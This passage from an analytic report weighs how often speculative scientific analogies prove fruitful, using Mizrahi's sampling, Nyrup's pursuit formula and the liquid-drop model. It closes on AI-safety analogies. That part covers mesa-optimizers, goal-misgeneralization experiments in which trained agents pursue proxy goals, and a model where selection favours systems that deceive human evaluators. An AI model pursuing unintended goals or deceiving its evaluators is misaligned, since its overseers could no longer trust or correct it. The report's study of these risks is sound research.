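The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that nobody selected them by outcome. Kelvin and Larmor both drew on MacCullagh, so the nine ethers and atoms provide less information than nine unrelated analogies would, and the real bound is looser than 28%. Including the missing failures would tighten it.

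This arithmetic also applies to critics. Naming four analogies that led nowhere does not show that speculative analogies rarely work, because four failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time even if half of all analogies succeeded.

### Sampling the record at random

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to settle a related dispute by random sampling. Many philosophers describe the history of science as a graveyard of theories, and they usually cite Larry Laudan's list of a dozen, which includes the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Mizrahi thinks Laudan picked his cases to make a point. Critics make the same complaint about using Maxwell and Bohr as examples of fruitful false analogies.

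*A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a philosopher's blog post, describes Mizrahi's original study. Mizrahi searched three Oxford dictionaries of science and a companion to the history of science for the word "theory", found 124 instances and drew 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned 15% of the sampled theories, and 27% were either abandoned or still under debate.

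Mizrahi repeated the exercise on a larger set in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, where a search for "theory", "entity" and "posit" produced 1,046 entries. Of the 40 he drew, scientists accepted 32, such as electrons and enzymes, and were debating 5. They had abandoned the other 3, which were the ether, absolute space and epigenesis (an old theory about how embryos develop).

He also drew 50 search results from life sciences articles and 50 from physics articles, all published by Springer, and found 32 current ideas in the life sciences sample and 42 in the physics sample. He then used the journal archive JSTOR to chart how often certain words appeared over time. "Oxygen" became more common, while "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, nearly disappeared.

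The philosopher K. Brad Wray called the original study preliminary and said that 40 theories were too few to settle the issue. The larger study also had a sample of 40. Three abandoned ideas in 40 is 7.5%, but the true share in those reference books could be from about 2% to 20%.

A more serious objection in the blog post is that dictionaries of current science are unlikely to include many discarded theories. Mizrahi replied that they include some, and said that caloric and phlogiston had turned up in his sample, but his table of the 40 entries lists neither. The Springer results have a similar problem, because he compared the number of current ideas in his samples with the number of discarded ones on Laudan's list and did not report how many discarded ideas were in the samples. He also listed the multiverse as debated in one table and as current in another.

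Recent theories have had less time to fail, as the blog post also points out. Mizrahi considers it a strength that modern work dominates the literature, because by one estimate scientists did three quarters of all their work in the last 30 to 40 years. But scientists mostly write about ideas they still use. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas survive, and that each survivor appears in 50 texts and each dead idea in one. The survivors then account for 5,000 of the 5,900 appearances, or 85%. A random sample of texts would therefore suggest a success rate close to Mizrahi's 80%, although only 10% of the ideas survived.

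Random sampling removes the bias of the person choosing the examples but not any bias already in the record, so the record has to come from a time before anybody knew the outcomes. A researcher could draw random pages from the *Philosophical Magazine* between 1860 and 1910, which Kragh calls the leading journal for British builders of atomic models. Two readers who don't know what became of the analogies would mark every passage where an author used a distant analogy to suggest something about the target. A historian would then trace each analogy through the thirty years after its publication.

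If 10 out of 200 analogies proved fruitful, the estimate would be 5%, with a range of about 2% to 9%, which would be much better than anything available now. It would cover only analogies printed in one journal, and mostly British ones, because French and German physicists distrusted mechanical models. Searching for the word "analogy" would be faster than reading whole pages, but it would miss comparisons that don't use the word.

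### One investigator's notebooks

Notebooks can include ideas that never reached a journal. In 1822 Faraday started one for hints, suggestions and objects of pursuit. One entry was a plan to convert magnetism into electricity, which he did nine years later. A notebook like this is the nearest thing in science to the printed directory of mutual funds, since he wrote the entries down before he knew which would work. His laboratory diary is much longer, with about 16,000 numbered entries.

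To estimate a rate, two readers could separately mark every place in Faraday's notebook where he reasoned from one subject to another, then look for each idea in his later entries and publications. Nobody appears to have published such a count, so the best figure from this source is still his own guess of less than a tenth.

Even a careful count would cover only Faraday. Historians study him because he was exceptionally successful, so his rate would probably be higher than other people's. A complete notebook would still leave out the ideas he dismissed before writing them down. The count would also have to sort plans like the one about magnetism by risk, because reversing a known effect is a much safer step than comparing atoms to planets.

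Without a person's notebooks, a researcher can still list the pictures that person published. Besides his atoms of 1904 and 1913, Thomson developed a theory of atoms as vortices in 1882, and in 1883 he explained electricity passing through a gas as the ether pulling pairs of vortices apart. In his memoir, published more than fifty years later and quoted by Baily, he said the vortex work had given him ideas he found valuable for the structure of the atom. None of the four pictures has a clear result, and zero in four is compatible with a success rate of up to 53%. A person's success is also weak evidence about their analogies; Thomson's greatest discovery, the electron, for example, came from experiments with cathode rays.

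### Success rates from other fields

Medical researchers test treatments on animals because they expect people to respond in a similar way. This is a near analogy, based on shared ancestry, and regulators record which treatments they approve. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Half of the treatments reached some kind of human study, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% gained regulatory approval.

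The same study found that positive results in animals and in people agreed 86% of the time. Both figures can be right, because most treatments fail or stall between an encouraging early trial and approval. Some prove unsafe or too weak in larger trials, and others lose funding. The estimated share of fruitful analogies is therefore much higher if an analogy counts when animals resemble people in the relevant way than if it counts only when the resemblance led to a medicine.

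Approval is a harder test than producing one lasting result or question, so distant analogies could be fruitful more than 5% of the time, even though the comparison between animals and humans is close and heavily funded. For animal research itself, 5% may be too high, because studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, or too low, because some of the 367 treatments may still win approval.

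Chan, Dow and Schunn (2015) tested the effect of distance more directly in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources of inspiration?* They studied a website where people proposed solutions to social problems and cited the examples that had inspired them. For hundreds of proposals across a dozen challenges, they used software to measure how conceptually distant each source was from the problem, and checked which proposals the experts running the challenges had shortlisted. Proposals that cited sources were shortlisted more often, but closer sources helped more than distant ones.

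That is evidence against the idea that distance itself is valuable. It is weaker evidence about rare breakthroughs, since panels shortlist ideas they already find promising, and Bohr's atom might have looked odd to them. The study also can't give a base rate for distant analogies in science, because it compares one kind of source with another in online design contests.

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined which journals were cited together in 17.9 million papers, and treated a pairing as unusual if the two journals were rarely cited together. Papers that relied mostly on conventional pairings but included a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as average to be among the most cited.

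Patents show a similar trade-off between average and best results. Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, found that inventions using new combinations of components were less useful on average but varied more, so they included more failures and more breakthroughs. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, found that highly novel papers also varied more and took longer to gain recognition.

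More recently, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The pivot penalty in research* that the further scientists and inventors moved from their own earlier work, the less impact their new papers and patents had. But a scientist who changes field also loses expertise and contacts, so the penalty doesn't directly measure what happens when someone stays in one field and borrows an idea from another.

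None of these studies measures how often unusual ideas succeed. A common definition of success is being among the 5% most cited papers, which fixes the average success rate at 5%. The studies can show that one kind of paper succeeds twice as often as another, but not whether 5% or 0.05% of the underlying ideas were good. They also leave out ideas that never became a paper or patent, and a citation can come from someone explaining why a paper is wrong.

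### A defensible range

Nobody appears to have measured the base rate directly. Dunbar's recordings come closest, but they contain almost no distant analogies and few outcomes.

If success means a clear result about the target, a rough upper limit of 30% is defensible for the success rate of distant analogies that somebody pursued into print. The nine analogies left after removing Bohr and Maxwell support a limit near that, and the failures missing from the two lists should lower the rate. The only defensible lower limit is that the rate is above zero, so 1% and 20% both fit the evidence. If success also includes disputed results and results in other fields, the rate could be well above 30%. No range can be given for passing ideas that people never wrote down.

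A modest study could distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 20%. A random sample of 50 pursued analogies would contain about ten clear successes if the rate were 20%, and most likely none if it were 1%. The slow part would be researching what became of each analogy.

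## What a low base rate implies for pursuing an analogy

The fourth premise of the argument from history is that speculative analogies are worth pursuing if false ones have caused great discoveries and such cases are typical. Nobody knows how typical they are. For distant analogies that someone pursued and published, success rates of 1% and 20% both fit the evidence. Even knowing that the rate was 1% would not be enough to decide whether to pursue an analogy, because that also depends on how valuable a success would be, what resources the work requires and how often fruitless analogies mislead people.

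### Working on an idea and believing it

The distinction between accepting an idea and pursuing it goes back to Larry Laudan's 1977 work. Pursuing an idea includes stating it more precisely, applying it to new problems and testing its consequences.

A low base rate directly weakens the case for accepting a new analogy. If 2% of distant analogies are fruitful, a new one with nothing else in its favour has about a 2% chance of being fruitful. The chance that it describes its target correctly may be even lower, since an analogy can be fruitful but false, as Maxwell's and Bohr's were.

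The standards for pursuing an idea are looser than those for accepting it. Duerr and Fischer (2025) argue in *Rationally warranted promise* that reasoning from similarity is a notoriously weak way to justify belief but a legitimate way to choose what to work on. Physicists can work on two incompatible models at the same time, though they can't sensibly accept both. *Pursuit and inquisitive reasons* (2022) lists a useful associated analogy as one reason to pursue a theory, and such reasons need not be evidence that the theory is true.

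The base rate still matters to the decision to pursue an analogy. Time spent on a fruitless one cannot be spent on anything else, and people who work on an idea for years may come to believe it.

### Nyrup's formula

The philosopher Rune Nyrup combines these considerations in a formula. As given by Nyrup, in *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, with the symbols written out, it reads

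EU(pursue H) = Pr(H) × Σ [U(attitude, H) × Pr(attitude | pursue H, H)]
+ Pr(not H) × Σ [U(attitude, not H) × Pr(attitude | pursue H, not H)]
− C(pursue H)

H is a hypothesis, and EU is the expected utility of pursuing it, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Pr(H) and Pr(not H) are the probabilities, before the work starts, that H is true and that it is false. The "attitude" is whether the researchers end up accepting H, rejecting it or remaining undecided, and Σ is the sum over these attitudes.

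U is how good or bad it is to hold an attitude, depending on whether H is true. For example, accepting a true hypothesis is a gain and accepting a false one is a loss. The probabilities inside the brackets are the chances that the work will lead researchers to each attitude. C is the time, money and other resources the work uses.

If H is the claim that a particular analogy is fruitful, Pr(H) starts at the base rate. The argument from history provides information about at most two quantities, the base rate and the value of a success. Maxwell's and Bohr's cases can't show how often sterile analogies mislead people, or how much work people put into those analogies.

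Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, warns that the formula's precision can mislead, because scientists often have only vague estimates to put into it. It is also unclear whether money and knowledge can be measured in the same units. An idea can also be worth pursuing because its failure will suggest a better one, but the formula covers this only if the value of rejecting H includes it. Nyrup uses the formula to show how the considerations trade off against one another, and this report does the same.

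### What the numbers come to

Let the cost of fully investigating an analogy be 1, and let a fruitful analogy be worth 100. These values are invented. If 2% of analogies are fruitful and the researchers always judge correctly, the average value of pursuing one is

0.02 × 100 − 1 = +1

So an analogy that will fail 98 times out of 100 can be worth pursuing. Now suppose that researchers have a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a sterile analogy, and that each such mistake loses 20 because other people build on it. The average becomes

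0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 0.10 × 20 − 1 = −0.96

The pursuit now loses about 1 on average. It would break even at a base rate of about 3%.

Suppose the researchers first run a test that costs 0.1, keeps every fruitful analogy and removes nine in ten sterile ones. Of every 1,000 analogies, 20 fruitful and 98 sterile ones go on to the full investigation, so its average cost falls from 1 to 0.118. The average loss from wrong acceptance falls from 1.96 to 0.196. The result is

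2 − 0.1 − 0.118 − 0.196 = +1.59

Without the test, the base rate would have to be about 4.5% to give the same value. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates.

| Base rate | Researchers always judge correctly | 10% chance of accepting a sterile analogy | Same chance, after a first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.3 |
| 1% | 0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| 2% | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.6 |
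| 5% | +4.0 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 20% | +19.0 | +17.4 | +19.5 |

Without a test, whether an analogy is worth pursuing depends on where the base rate lies between 1% and 20%, and nobody knows where in that range it lies. An early test makes pursuit worthwhile at any base rate above about 0.4%, so it can matter more than an accurate estimate of the base rate.

The test doesn't need to be very good at keeping fruitful analogies. In this example it could reject almost four in five of them and still break even at a base rate of 2%. Pauli's criticism of Kronig's spinning electron, like such a test, rejected a fruitful idea, but physics lost little because two other people soon had the same idea.

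But the test has to catch the sterile analogies that researchers would otherwise accept. If it removed only those they would have rejected anyway, it would reduce the work but not the damage from wrongly accepting analogies, and the average value would be about −0.2.

Fischer's *Pursuitworthy Experiments* (2026) describes what makes an experiment a good use of resources. A clear signal and high precision increase how much researchers can expect to learn. A simple design reduces the resources needed, as does continuity with earlier experiments, which lets researchers reuse skills and equipment. Faraday's test for a link between gravity and electricity fits this description, since it used an existing shot tower.

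Failure can also be worth something. From the 1980s until they found the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to be informative whether or not the particle existed. If correctly rejecting a sterile analogy were worth 1 in the example, the value of the untested pursuit would rise from about −1 to about −0.1.

A low probability can even count in favour of pursuit. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that sometimes "the very fact that a hypothesis is improbable recommends it" for a trial. He meant hypotheses that could be examined quickly unless they were true. He compared research to the game of twenty questions, where a good question narrows the possibilities whatever the answer. Nyrup shows that a lower probability raises the value of pursuit if the expected gain from the work is greater when the hypothesis is false than when it is true. Quick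 refutations meet this condition, but years spent developing a speculative analogy do not.

The payoff of 100 needs as much scrutiny as the base rate. An estimate based on Maxwell and Bohr uses two of the most valuable successes in physics, and people probably forget modest successes more easily than great ones. If the average fruitful analogy were worth 30, pursuing an analogy at a 2% base rate would lose 0.4 even with perfect judgement. With the first test and the 10% risk of error, it would gain about 0.2.

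### Gamow's liquid drop

Nyrup's main historical example is the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus, which he also discusses in his published paper *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei*. His account follows the work of the historian Roger Stuewer.

In 1928 George Gamow, a Russian doctoral student, suggested treating the nucleus as a small drop of water held together by surface tension. Physicists knew that a nucleus weighs slightly less than its separate parts, and that this difference, the mass defect, measures the energy binding them together. Gamow pictured the nucleus as a collection of alpha particles, balanced their motion against the surface tension, and tried to calculate the mass defect of each element.

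Bohr and Rutherford supported the work from 1929 to 1931. Gamow's curve had roughly the right shape, but his figures were accurate only for the lighter elements. He thought electrons inside the nucleus might explain the error, since physicists then believed nuclei contained them. When he tried to include them, he ran into the Klein paradox, a result in quantum theory that made it hard to explain how electrons could be confined in so small a space. By the summer of 1930 he was turning to other problems.

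Other physicists kept working on the model without being confident it was right. In 1930 Rutherford called it "admittedly imperfect and speculative" but of much interest as the first attempt to interpret the mass-defect curve. After the discovery of the neutron in 1932, Werner Heisenberg and Carl von Weizsäcker revised the model to fit the measurements better. Bohr and others used it to explain artificial radioactivity, picturing a nucleus that absorbs a neutron, heats up and loses particles by evaporation.

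The core of the modern formula for the binding energy is short:

B ≈ a×A − b×A^(2/3) − c×Z²/A^(1/3)

A is the total number of protons and neutrons, Z is the number of protons, and a, b and c are constants fitted to measurements. The first term is there because each particle attracts only its near neighbours, as molecules in a liquid do. The second corrects for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours. The third accounts for the electrical repulsion between protons, which has no counterpart in an ordinary drop of water.

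In 1938 and 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the liquid-drop model to explain nuclear fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits after absorbing a neutron. Stretching a nucleus increases its surface, which takes energy, but moves its protons apart, which releases energy. In a nucleus as heavy as uranium these effects nearly cancel, so a small disturbance can make it stretch, narrow in the middle and break in two.

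The analogy was therefore fruitful, but not clearly false. A nucleus does resemble a liquid in the way that mattered, because its particles attract only their neighbours. Gamow was wrong to build the nucleus from alpha particles and electrons, but later physicists could replace them and keep the liquid-drop model.

### Why physicists worked on the drop

Philosophers explain in different ways why an analogy can be a reason to pursue an idea, and each explanation affects a different term in the formula.

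Wesley Salmon argued in 1967 that an analogy raises the probability of a hypothesis, Pr(H), before anyone has tested it. On this view, a reason for pursuing an idea is a weak reason for believing it. Paul Bartha gave a similar account in 2010, in which an analogy can give a hypothesis some support, but whether to investigate it then depends on separate information about costs and benefits.

Norman Campbell thought in 1920 that theories built on mechanical analogies were more likely to be false than simple generalisations from observation. He accepted this lower probability because such theories, if true, would be more valuable, as they might unify subjects that had seemed separate. Picturing a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls, for example, connects heat with momentum.

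Nyrup thinks that none of these explanations fits the liquid drop. Physicists in 1930 had no clear reason to think it more probable than many other possible models. They also didn't expect to unify water drops with nuclei, since the two would obviously need different explanations. He thinks the analogy attracted physicists because they already knew how to model a drop. Adapting a familiar method usually takes less time than inventing one, which lowers C. It also makes a successful explanation easier to understand, which raises the payoff.

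Gamow's curve had the right shape, and Bartha could reply that this was some evidence for the model. But that evidence came from comparing a calculation with measurements, not from the resemblance between nuclei and water. Nyrup better explains why Gamow and his supporters chose this calculation.

Campbell called analogy "the greatest hindrance" to establishing theories, because a theory that has to fit both the facts and an analogy is harder to find than one that only has to fit the facts. Nyrup answers that the extra constraint can be an advantage when scientists have too many possible ideas and need to decide which deserve attention.

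But a familiar method doesn't remove the risk of error. In the worked example, halving the cost of the full investigation improves the result of pursuing the analogy untested from about −1 to about −0.5, which is still a loss.

### Whether the liquid drop is a survivor too

Historians study the liquid-drop model partly because it led to the explanation of fission. Nyrup mentions in a footnote that other analogies influenced work on the nucleus, but he doesn't follow what became of them. His case is as subject to survivorship bias as Maxwell's or Bohr's.

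That doesn't make his explanation wrong. Whether Rutherford had good reasons in 1930 doesn't depend on what happened in 1938, just as a sensible bet is still sensible after it loses. But anyone who claims that familiar methods generally make analogies worth pursuing would need to count the cases in which a familiar method failed.

Kelvin's vortex atom was a failed analogy if success means explaining atoms. Helmholtz had already worked out the mathematics of vortices, so Kelvin, like Gamow, had a method ready to transfer. According to Molinari's *Disanalogies as a failure of De-idealization*, Kelvin knew by 1887 that the theory was in serious trouble because vortex rings appeared to be unstable. Yet physicists treated it as a credible candidate for more than a decade afterwards. Molinari attributes this to the lack of a strong rival and to the theory's appeal to mathematical physicists as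 a possible theory of everything. The existing mathematics made each new paper easier to write, but physicists kept writing them, so the total work still grew.

A quick early test would not have saved the vortex-atom researchers much work. Smoke rings lasted well in the laboratory, so the easiest test available wrongly suggested that Kelvin's rings were stable. Kelvin never had a complete proof that they were unstable, and a full analysis of the simplest ring appeared only in 1973. The first test in the worked example removes nine in ten sterile analogies, but some questions have no such test when people need one.

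### Moving an analogy away from the base rate

The base rate applies to an analogy about which nothing else is known. Bartha proposed three conditions for a plausible analogical argument:

- **Prior association:** in the source, some features depend on others in a known way. In a water drop, for example, surface tension depends on attraction between neighbouring molecules.
- **Potential for generalisation:** the target has features that correspond to those in the source. Boyle's comparison between gems and amber is weak here, because the healing particles it needed were themselves a guess.
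- **No critical difference:** nothing known about the target rules the relation out. Galileo's barge fails here. His mechanism produces one high tide a day, while most coasts have two.

Applying these conditions would have ruled out some bad analogies with little work, but it would also have led to mistakes. The vortex atom arguably met all three in 1867, when nobody yet knew that the rings were unstable. Bohr's atom failed the last condition, because an orbiting electron should spiral into the nucleus.

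Molinari's paper adds a way to look for critical differences. Every analogy depends on simplifications, and Molinari argues that an analogy fails when scientists can't relax a simplification that it needs for its main purpose. Galileo gave an early example with animal bones. A large animal's bones can be treated as enlarged copies of a small animal's only if weight is ignored. Weight grows with volume, while a bone's strength grows with the area of its cross-section, so a large animal needs disproportionately thick bones.

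Kelvin wanted vortices to explain why atoms last. A thin vortex ring is stable in the leading approximation for a very small core, but almost always unstable in a more exact calculation, so his explanation depended on the simplification that failed. Gamow's difficulty with the liquid-drop model in 1930 concerned the electrons he had included, which turned out not to be in the nucleus. The model improved when physicists added electrical repulsion and other corrections.

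A low base rate suggests first testing the simplification that the analogy's purpose depends on most. But a failed test is not a reliable reason to stop, because Bohr was right to continue despite the problem with his atom's stability.

If fruitful analogies are five times as likely as sterile ones to meet Bartha's conditions, meeting them raises the odds that an analogy is fruitful fivefold. At a base rate of 2%, the odds would rise from 1:49 to 5:49, a chance of about 9%. Even a ratio of 1.5 would raise the chance to about 3%, which is what the untested pursuit needed to break even. An analogy that fails the conditions would have a chance below 2%.

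Nobody has measured these ratios. To measure them, people would have to judge old analogies without knowing how they turned out, because it is easy to find a convincing prior association in an analogy that worked. The ratios would also be smaller if the base rate came from published analogies, because most of those had probably already passed some informal version of these checks.

### Estimating a payoff in advance

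The calculations so far assume that somebody can estimate a payoff before doing the work. A blog post, *What Should We Do in Science?*, describes an objection that Jamie Shaw made in 2022, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. People judge a line of research by what they currently know, but the research may overturn that knowledge. Galileo's work clashed with much of what his contemporaries accepted, so by their standards they should have ignored it. On this view, nobody can tell which research was worth pursuing until afterwards.

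The post replies that people can predict some things about research without predicting its results. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but engineers can judge whether an experiment is likely to answer the question. *Pursuitworthiness in the Scheme of Futures* (Virmajoki, 2023) suggests assessing the criteria for pursuit against several possible futures of science instead of one forecast.

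Nyrup adds that if people could predict nothing about how research will go, they would have no reason to prefer one line of research to another. The objection therefore damages the argument from history as much as it damages that argument's critics, because the argument depends on predicting the success of new analogies from the success of old ones.

A rough estimate of what a fruitful analogy would be worth may be enough to decide whether to pursue one. In the worked example, with a base rate of 2% and the 10% risk of error, a fruitful analogy has to be worth at least 148 times the work of a full investigation to justify pursuit. With the first test, it has to be worth only about 21 times the work. It is easier to judge whether a success would be worth more than 21 times the work than whether it would be worth 100 or 200 times.

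Duerr and Fischer assess an idea's likely benefits and costs without exact figures. They judge the benefits by its prospect of explaining a lot, unifying separate subjects or fitting the evidence, and the costs by features such as simplicity and familiarity. In their account, useful analogies with well-understood areas lower the costs. A knowledgeable and impartial evaluator weighs these features against one another, and reasonable evaluators can disagree.

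To keep the weighing from being arbitrary, evaluators compare their priorities with scientific achievements they admire, and adjust both until they agree. Survivorship bias could return at this step, because Duerr and Fischer expect most evaluators to choose uncontroversial examples, and the first they name is Bohr's model of the atom. Someone who learned from such examples to give great weight to unifying power and elegant mathematics would probably have given the vortex atom a high score. Evaluators should therefore check their priorities against failures as well. Duerr and Fischer's advice to use examples that faced serious rivals partly does this, because it brings in some of the ideas that lost.

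A low base rate is also a reason to spread the risk over several projects. At a base rate of 2%, a researcher who pursues five unrelated analogies has about a 90% chance that none will be fruitful, while a scientific community that pursues 150 has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The favourable averages in the worked example are therefore more useful to a large community than to one researcher, and only if the failures take little time and money and nobody builds on them.

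## What the analogies used in AI safety have led to

The fifth premise of the argument from history is that AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, is enough like past science for the lesson to apply. The field has a short history of its own, so we can examine what its analogies have produced. As with atoms and ethers, the best place to start is a list compiled without regard to which analogies succeeded.

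### Fifty-five analogies for AI

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) surveys 55 analogies that experts, policymakers and the public have used for AI. Maas sorts them into five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and its side effects. He also notes what each analogy draws policymakers' attention to. Calling AI a black box, for example, emphasises that nobody can see how it reaches its answers.

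Like the printed directory of mutual funds from 1977, Maas's survey was compiled before anyone could know which entries would succeed. A historian could therefore trace each analogy in 2053 and apply the thirty-year rule.

But Maas calls the list non-exhaustive and describes no search method, and he could only find analogies that people were already repeating. He also uses "analogy" and "metaphor" more or less interchangeably. Only about twenty of his 55 entries compare AI with something else, such as electricity, an alien or a parrot. The rest mostly describe AI directly, as a labour substitute or a source of legal uncertainty. A base rate over all 55 would be too low for the same reason that a rate over all of Dunbar's 99 remarks would be.

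Maas wrote for policymakers, so he recorded policy implications rather than research results. His list has no entry for chimpanzees, although people who worry about AI often mention them. Its entry for evolution is about AI systems finding surprising or perverse solutions, whereas AI safety researchers more often use evolution to argue that a trained system could have goals its trainers never gave it.

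The survey can therefore help count the analogies used in AI safety, but not those that proved fruitful. Counting those requires tracing individual analogies. The four traced below are among the best known in the field, so documents about them are easier to find, but they are a poor sample.

### Natural selection and unintended goals

Engineers build a neural network by connecting many simple units through adjustable numbers called weights. They don't write the rules the network follows, but use a training process that changes the weights to improve a score. The usual process, gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would improve the score, then moves the weight slightly in that direction.

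Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what would happen if a trained network searched for good plans by its own standard. They called the training process the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer. The network's standard would have to produce high scores during training, but it could differ from the training score in other situations.

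Hubinger and colleagues compared training an AI system to natural selection, which favoured whatever spread an organism's genes. Natural selection produced human brains that can plan, but people plan for other things, and some decide not to have children. Similarly, an AI system trained on exactly the right score might still pursue something else. Hubinger and colleagues called the task of preventing this the inner alignment problem.

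A footnote in "Risks from Learned Optimization" says that its comparison with evolution is not expected "to live up to intense scrutiny" and is offered as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. The paper also makes the same point without biology. Suppose a program learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward, so nobody can tell which it has learned until it encounters a blue door.

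Experiments followed within a few years. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs by rewarding them for success in simple video games, then changed the games. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added more cases, including one in a language model, a network trained to predict text. The first four rows below come from the first paper and the last three from the second.

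| Task | What the system learned from | What it did when conditions changed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reward for reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end | Ran to the end and often missed the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reward for reaching cheese, always in the top right corner | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | Chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time |
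| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, when keys were scarce | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |
| Coloured spheres | Reward for visiting spheres in the right order, beside an expert | Followed a partner that visited them in the wrong order |
| Apples and monsters | Reward for apples, in short games full of monsters | Kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone |
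| Sums with unknowns | Ten sample dialogues, each with two unknowns to ask about | Asked "What's 6?" when nothing was unknown |

In each case the system kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a system that breaks, because a capable system with the wrong goal can do far more damage.

The CoinRun failure was also easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the program went for the coin much more often. Shah and colleagues eliminated the shield habit by training on games of 100 steps instead of 25, so that the program sometimes played with no monsters left.

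A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how much the standard program ignored the coin. The program got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline program. This small difference could have come from the standard program being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

These results confirm only part of what Hubinger and colleagues proposed. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for whatever scores well on an objective, and behaviour alone can't establish that a system does this. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition doesn't require a goal represented inside the network. A program that runs to the right may have learned only to do that, without representing any goal.

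Later work has mostly continued to study behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared training methods and checked that the programs that failed were still competent. Those programs scored well on a proxy goal that the researchers had never used in training.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent built on a language model in small grid worlds. The agent reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the agent's route.

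*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof that if two substantially different goals fit the training situations equally well, a training method can produce a system that pursues the wrong one in other situations. The proof does not establish how likely this is.

The evolution analogy helped start this line of work. Hubinger and colleagues mention that an older name for the idea, "optimization daemons", came out of discussions about humans and evolution. They thought the name was misleading and wanted to replace it.

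It is less clear how much the later experiments owe to the evolution analogy. Langosco and colleagues took two of their games from earlier suggestions by Hubinger and by another writer on AI safety, Matthew Barnett, and neither game involves biology. They also compare the failure to a familiar one in which a network relies on an unreliable clue. For example, if all the dogs in its training pictures are white, it may learn that white animals are dogs. A researcher who knew about that problem could have thought of moving the coin without thinking about evolution.

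Langosco and colleagues also credit Satinder Singh and others with drawing the analogy with evolution in 2010, though to recommend proxies rather than to worry about them. Singh's group had noticed that a program with limited experience often does better by the true measure if its designers reward it for a proxy. They took evolution as a model of good design, since an animal that enjoys rich food may leave more descendants than one that tries to work out how to do so.

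### The dispute over the evolution analogy

The strongest case for the analogy comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the 2019 paper. Natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. It selected by a simple criterion, the spread of genes, for hundreds of millions of years, yet the intelligent creatures it produced don't care about spreading their genes. One case can't establish a law, but anyone who expects training to install the intended goal needs to explain why AI will turn out differently.

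Critics, including the AI researcher Quintin Pope, reply that the analogy compares the wrong things. Evolution adjusted the genome, not the connections in anyone's brain. The genome has about three billion letters and can hold roughly 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution could therefore shape only a learning process and some basic drives, and each person's brain learned the rest during life.

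Unlike evolution, gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly. On this view, training is more like the learning that happens during one person's lifetime, and evolution is more like the engineers choosing a design and a reward.

A further objection is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not turn that concept into a desire. A language model learns from text that discusses human wishes at length, so it may already be able to represent the intended goal.

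People have also done extremely well in evolutionary terms, since there are more than eight billion of them. Defenders of the analogy answer that this happened before reliable contraception, and that birth rates have since fallen below replacement in many countries. They expect the mismatch to appear when conditions change, as it did in CoinRun.

The critics are right that we can't infer from evolution how often training will go wrong. Evolution is a single case with a different mechanism, and engineers, unlike evolution, can notice the fault and correct it, for example by moving the coin in 2% of the CoinRun levels. But to do that, they have to know which two goals the training situations fail to distinguish. Langosco and colleagues knew because they had set up the levels to study that confusion.

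The defenders' more modest claim, that a correct training score doesn't guarantee the intended goal, is correct. Experiments have shown this problem under gradient descent, so the argument no longer depends on the analogy with evolution, just as Maxwell's theory no longer depended on his vortices after 1865. In one experiment, a program trained directly to collect coins still ran past them, which also counters the suggestion that direct adjustment is enough to prevent the problem.

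AI safety researchers also use evolution in a separate way, which should count as a different analogy. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) treats successive AI systems as a population in which each generation designs the next. It replaces random mutation with deliberate design, one of the differences that critics of the older analogy point to. In this model, if deceiving human evaluators helps a system propagate, selection will favour deception along with ability. Nobody has yet observed such a population, so the result depends on the model's assumptions.

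### Brains and cells

Brains are a closer source of analogies for AI than planets were for atoms, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neuron on the biological one in 1943. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks are doing, have also borrowed from biology.

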